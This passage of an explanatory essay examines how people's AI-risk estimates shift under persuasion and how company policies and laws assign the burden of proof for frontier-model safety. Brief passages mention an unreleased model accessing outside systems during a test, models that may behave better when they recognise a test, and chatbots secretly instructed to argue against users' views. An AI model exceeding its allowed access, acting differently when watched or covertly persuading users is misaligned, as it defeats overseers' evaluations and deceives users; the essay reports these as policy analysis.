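In an earlier round, Grace and Young had listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. They did not randomly assign people to the two versions within one poll, and they call the exercise small and scrappy. Still, the reversal suggests that a test presenting only the case for alarm may not show how people respond when they also hear counterarguments, as they usually do in public debate.

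Larger experiments have measured concern instead of probability. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. The headlines described AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society, or its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This tests the distraction complaint more directly than the trends in funding and legislation that Swoboda and colleagues relied on. However, the experiments measured individuals' concerns, and a legislature or newsroom with limited time could still neglect one problem for the other.

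*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to compare themes that might mobilise the public. Risks to jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A person can believe that extinction is possible and still do nothing about it, so a campaign that raises people's estimates of the risk may not gain supporters.

### How far conversation moves opinion, and for how long

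Two much larger studies of persuasion by AI systems help put these figures in proportion. One was about British policy questions and charitable donations, and the other was about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Neither study asked anyone to forecast AI risk.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The humans included world-champion debaters, who prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinions on policy further than any group of humans. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale just after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect shrank from 7.3 points to 0.4, an effect that chance could explain.

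If the Harvard audience's shift of about six points faded at the same rate, roughly one point would remain by the end of 2026. Changes in forecasts of AI risk may fade differently from changes in opinions on policy, and people who attend a book talk may go on to read the book. Even so, a survey taken at the door is weak evidence of a lasting change.

A late follow-up also helps control for demand effects. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who were only being polite to the researchers would be unlikely to do so again months later. The remaining 1.9 points are therefore probably real. Nobody can tell how much of the missing 11 points was politeness and how much was sincere persuasion that wore off.

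Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for their own purposes. They secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people with a secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income, and the rest usually saw a sentence or two in a conversation about something else.

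Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary life. Their comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because they measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded as much as the effects in the British study, it would shrink to about 0.05 within months. Their main point still applies to AI risk, because experimenters pay people to read an argument to the end, while most people seldom come across one in ordinary life and can stop reading when they do.

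### Moving people and making them more accurate

All these experiments measure whether people changed their views, but none shows whether the new views were closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which AI systems talked people into them, so persuading people is not evidence of being right.

In the researchers' data, the number of checkable claims a group of persuaders made was the best predictor of how far they moved opinion. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the best debaters disappeared. Listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false. The researchers did not randomly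 vary the number of claims alone, so other features of long, fast replies may also matter. Still, winning over an audience with many factual claims does not show that the claims are correct, whichever side of the AI dispute the debater is on.

For a forecast, the difference between persuasion and accuracy has a simple form. Let t be the probability that the best possible reasoning would give to an event, and p the probability that a person gives it. If the person's score is the squared distance between p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), then:

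expected score = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

A lower score is better, and only the first term depends on the person. Moving up from p to q therefore improves the expected score only if t is above the halfway point between them. A Harvard attendee who went from 50% to 70% became more accurate if t is above 60% and less accurate if it is below. Soares presumably thinks the evening improved his audience's judgment, and a superforecaster at 0.1% must think it made their judgment worse, but the survey is not evidence for either view.

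Attendees who had known only a little about the subject became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose risk estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs, but an hour with one speaker could equally make newcomers feel surer without teaching them enough to judge.

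Researchers could measure accuracy by asking questions that will soon be resolved. They could randomly assign people to read the best case for rapid progress, the best case for a slowdown, both or neither, and then ask them to forecast METR's time horizon six months ahead. Comparing the groups' scores would show which reading, if any, improved accuracy most. The result would bear only indirectly on extinction risk, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

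### Testing the burden of proof itself

Grace and Young came closest to testing a change of default when they removed the counterarguments, but this changed both what people read and which side seemed to need an answer. Isolating the burden of proof requires keeping the evidence the same and changing only the rule for deciding, which none of the studies above did.

A suitable test could use a file of safety results for an invented AI model. Every volunteer reads the file, decides whether the company may release the model, and estimates the probability that the model would cause serious harm. One group is told that the company may go ahead unless the file shows that the model is probably dangerous. Another is told that the company must wait unless the file shows that the model is probably safe. A control group gets no rule. Each of these three groups is divided among reassuring, mixed and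 alarming versions of the file, which makes nine groups in all.

If people treat the burden of proof as a court does, it will change their decisions mainly when the evidence is mixed, as it did for the coal miners with evenly balanced medical evidence. It should not change their probability estimates, because the rule contains no information about the model. Volunteers might still take a strict rule as a hint that somebody thinks the model is dangerous, so the experimenter should choose the rule by coin toss and tell them so. If their estimates changed anyway, people would be letting a rule about what to do affect what they believe, and some of the disagreement over AI risk could come from the default each side started with.

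If 50% of one group would hold the model back and 60% of another would, the experimenter would need nearly 400 people in each group, or about 3,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is only slightly more than Velez and colleagues recruited, and each volunteer would finish in half an hour instead of three months.

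## Company policies and laws that say who must prove what

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies and legislatures make the same choice about real models. When tests of a new model are inconclusive, its developer follows a written rule, which people could write without first agreeing about AI's future.

### Safeguards Anthropic could not show were unnecessary

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it was dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. The company's safety policy required them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests than the company's previous best model, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level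 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out" the need for the safeguards, and adopted them as a precaution while it continued testing.

The policy had set this default in advance. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that a model needs the stricter protections if it has reached a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic's own staff applied this test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed it earlier in the year, but Opus 4 did not. The company still released Opus 4, with more than 100 controls against theft of the model and with filters that block a narrow range of material on biological weapons.

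These measures imposed a fairly small burden. The filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some harmless requests by mistake, and Anthropic could remove them if later tests put Opus 4 below the capability threshold. The small burden made the decision threshold (C/L) low, so even people who doubt that chatbots help anyone build weapons could accept the rule. If the policy had kept every doubtful model off the market, the same test results would have stopped Anthropic from selling its main new product, and its staff would have had a much stronger reason to interpret the results as reassuring.

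### A threshold that counts expectations

Anthropic was less cautious about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less definite in a fuller version that it kept private. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

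Under the May 2025 default, Anthropic would have had to treat this threshold as crossed, because 1.97 is not "sufficiently far below" 2. Instead, it announced "not yet", treating the threshold as uncrossed until somebody showed otherwise.

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, in part because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

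From August to October, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

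If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, or 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. On these figures, whoever had to prove their side would fail, whether they claimed that AI had doubled the pace or that it hadn't. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

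On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies to a speed-up that the company either observes or expects.

A rule that a forecast can trigger is useful when the event might come too fast for anyone to react. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a test result, so the company largely decides when the rule applies. Meeting a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did, because Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 and no longer has to stop while its competitors continue.

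### OpenAI's safety cases

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Coulton reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI* (2025) that by December 2025 the company was planning as though any new model might pose a high risk.

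In August 2026, OpenAI acted before it had proof. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had also just accessed outside systems during a test, so the preliminary evidence was not the only reason for the pause.

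A month later, OpenAI proposed a more demanding default. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which engineers already write for aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot get out of its test environment", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A gap in the argument counts against the developer even if nobody has found a danger. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

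OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the rules as of November. The company has introduced safety cases, and it reviews a model before staff can use it and again before the public can.

OpenAI both writes these arguments and decides whether they are good enough. In court, the party with the burden of proof doesn't decide whether it has met it. People who write a safety case may also begin by assuming its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", which had turned the safety case into paperwork. The written rule required the people who claimed the aircraft was safe to prove it, but in practice they treated safety as the default.

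### Limits on how capable AI may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They argue, in a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Development would continue much as Andreessen wants until it reached a limit, where something like Yampolskiy's rule would apply.

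Such a rule needs a way to tell where the limit is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit might forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone.

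Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because reinforcement learning teaches them to solve science problems and write code without necessarily improving their prediction of text. A company at the limit could keep making its models more capable through more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expects the limit to push companies to do that. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure. They would at least have to agree on which text to use, since the same model has a higher perplexity on difficult material, and make sure that nobody trained on it.

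These disputes are about the trigger, and Kaplan accepts the general idea of pacing, so two competitors agree in principle that a developer should have to show something before going further. They have not agreed on what the developer must show or who would judge it. A company that crossed a limit early would currently face no penalty except criticism.

### Laws that demand information

Governments have moved further on penalties but have mostly asked companies for less. The largest developers face three main sets of rules.

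| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must provide | Test results, risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, and incident reports | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
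| Who receives it | The European Commission | The public and the state's emergency office | The public and the state's financial regulator |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities great enough to pose a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. With that notice, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and if the Commission rejects them, the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply. For models trained with less computation, the burden is on the Commission, which must decide that a model is equally capable before it can impose those duties.

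Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Its provider would have to rebut the presumption in the EU but would have no duties under California's law, although the model is equally dangerous in both places.

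The number of operations is easy to check, but it is becoming a worse measure of capability. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. If the computing needed for a given capability halves each year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations will take about an eighth as many three years later, and the presumption will no longer cover a model trained with that number. The Commission can change the threshold, but somebody must first notice that it is outdated.

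California's law sets a burden of production without much of a burden of persuasion. A company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for making false statements or ignoring its own framework. The company doesn't have to convince anyone that its models are safe. TensorFeed calls the law "narrow by design" because it leaves smaller companies alone. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before the bill became law, the governor and legislators replaced that standard with disclosure rules like California's.

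Companies can meet several of these demands with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the risks that California law calls catastrophic and those that EU law calls systemic. It applies to models that OpenAI has released. For the risk that a model escapes oversight, it also applies to some models that only OpenAI's staff use.

### Approval before release, or power to block

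Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would go further. None had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

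Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models. Tests show that eight are safe enough and two are too dangerous, but are inconclusive about the other ten. If companies need approval, eight models reach the market, compared with 18 if the regulator has to justify blocking a model. The difference grows if the regulator is understaffed, because models with unfinished reviews stay off the market under the first rule and reach it under the second. But the standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it, because the two rules would produce nearly the same result if the regulator could block a model on mere suspicion.

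Under a 1976 US law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new industrial chemical, and it could begin production if the agency did nothing. The company did not have to test the chemical for safety first, and the agency could generally order tests only if it already had evidence that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk. In 2005 Congress's auditors reported that only about 15% of the notices included any health or safety test data. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now reach a decision about each new chemical before anyone can make it.

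The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could look for evidence before anyone had shown a danger, which would avoid part of that problem. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Depending on the final wording, victims might not have to prove that someone at the company acted wrongly.

### A ban until scientists agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, places a much heavier burden on developers. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or what share of the public would have to agree.

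Consensus is a hard standard to meet because a determined minority can prevent it. The researchers at the Munk Debate could not agree on whether AI threatens humanity, and some scientists would expect any superintelligence to be uncontrollable whatever the evidence. The statement also requires public support, which is a separate condition from safety because most people might not want even a safe machine. So besides setting a rule about evidence, the statement gives the public a veto over a change that would affect everyone.

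Altman and Brockman's proposal would allow development in steps, and each step could provide evidence about the next. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can answer that the last safe step may be hard to recognise. But a ban might prevent scientists from learning how to control very capable systems, if they can learn this only by building some. They could still study weaker systems under the ban, though it is unclear how much those would reveal about stronger ones.

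### Whether to wait for evidence

Critics of such rules often ask for "evidence-based" policy. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, he agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster, but he wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, calls on governments to base their rules on a scientific understanding of the risks. It also calls for more openness from developers and for ways to detect harm early.

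Waiting has advantages. A legislature that acts early may regulate the wrong thing, for example by controlling computing power just before efficiency becomes more important. Companies build their businesses around existing rules, and officials seldom remove a rule that has outlived its purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction probabilities strengthen the case for waiting, since a costly rule is hard to defend if nobody can estimate its benefit.

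Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high bar for evidence favours inaction. Some risks are easier to document than others, and a government that acts only on well-documented ones will systematically neglect harms that are new, spread out or hard to measure. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded the same high bar to delay regulation. They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 ways for governments to do so, including requiring developers to document and report what they know.

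The history of tobacco shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence. It is weaker evidence for acting early in general, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Opponents of acting early can also choose cases that suit them, such as saccharin. In 1977 Congress required warning labels on products containing saccharin, after studies found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the cancer depended on features of rats that people don't share, and Congress removed the requirement in 2000.

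The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio and published in January 2025, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures they take early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and it may be too late to do anything if capabilities jump suddenly.

How bad the dilemma is depends on the chance that a clear warning comes in time. Keep the cost C, loss L and probability p of the simple threshold formula, and let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, a clear warning will arrive early enough for the precaution still to work. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs C if the warning comes and L if it doesn't, but only when the danger is real, so waiting is better if:

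p × [qC + (1 − q)L] < C

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the formula implies that the sceptics in the 2023 study, who put the probability at 0.12%, should wait if they think the chance of a timely warning is above about 17%. The worried experts, who put the probability at 20%, should wait only if they think that chance is above 99.6%. At a probability of 1%, the threshold is about 90%.

Someone who wants to wait therefore needs a view about warnings as well as about the danger. Casper and colleagues' measures would raise q, which ought to appeal to people who favour waiting, and most of the measures cost far less than a ban. Those people would stop supporting the measures once they became expensive. The formula also assumes that people will act on a warning and that the precaution will cost no more later. Both assumptions are doubtful once an industry has billions of users.

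### Proving a negative

A developer can prove a limited negative, although people on both sides complain that nobody can prove a negative. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was below the threshold for its stricter safeguards, but it did conclude from the same round of testing that the model was below the next threshold. A model that fails at the easy parts of building a weapon almost certainly can't do the hard parts. Such arguments work only while models are weak. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, its developer has to show that the model won't do it or that something would stop it.

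Testing can then support only a limited claim. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below some level, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes:

n ≈ 3/p

To show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. But a model with a rate just under that would still fail almost 100,000 times in a billion requests. To meet Price's standard of 1 in 10 million, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A law that set a maximum failure rate could therefore be strict and still possible to satisfy, at least for harms that are frequent and small enough to count.

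People who want to wait for evidence of harm also have to prove a negative, that no catastrophe will arrive without warning. A record of small accidents without a large one does not establish that. The rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid demanding impossible proof from either side and instead require something narrower, such as a test result, a margin below a threshold or an argument that other people can inspect.

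### When one side holds the evidence

A developer knows far more about its unreleased models than any critic does, and courts often put a burden on the party with better access to the facts. That is a strong reason to make companies produce evidence, whatever one thinks of the risk. But the evidence may embarrass a company or help its competitors.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let it state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check the basis for METR's conclusions, or for the expectations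 that led Anthropic to declare its threshold met five days later.

When a party in a lawsuit withholds evidence without a good excuse, a court may assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. How strongly to assume this about a company that redacts data depends on how often it would also redact reassuring data. Suppose Anthropic would redact alarming data 90% of the time and reassuring data 60% of the time. A redaction would then be only 1.5 times as likely if the data were alarming as if they were reassuring. If Anthropic had no competitors to worry about and would redact reassuring data only 5% of the time, a redaction would be 18 times as likely if the data were alarming.

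The worry about competitors is plausible. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki wrote when he published OpenAI's perplexity figures that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The worry is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic also dropped, midway through METR's work, a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, since METR could have reported a general judgment without giving away any figures. However, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three things the company wants to measure for the public.

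California's law lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version doesn't help readers today, but it makes it riskier for a company to hide merely embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret.

An outside evaluator can also read the evidence and report a conclusion, as METR did, and such reports seem to change minds. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR's assessment had led many people to expect faster progress, though he had already expected it and changed his own view only a little. He was surprised that METR's own staff had not anticipated much acceleration. That makes the report more persuasive, because the staff were not looking to confirm something they already believed.

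METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needed the company's permission to enter, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions might affect its future access. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, but it could still withdraw that access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, and the company could not refuse a subpoena so easily. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not need a company's permission.
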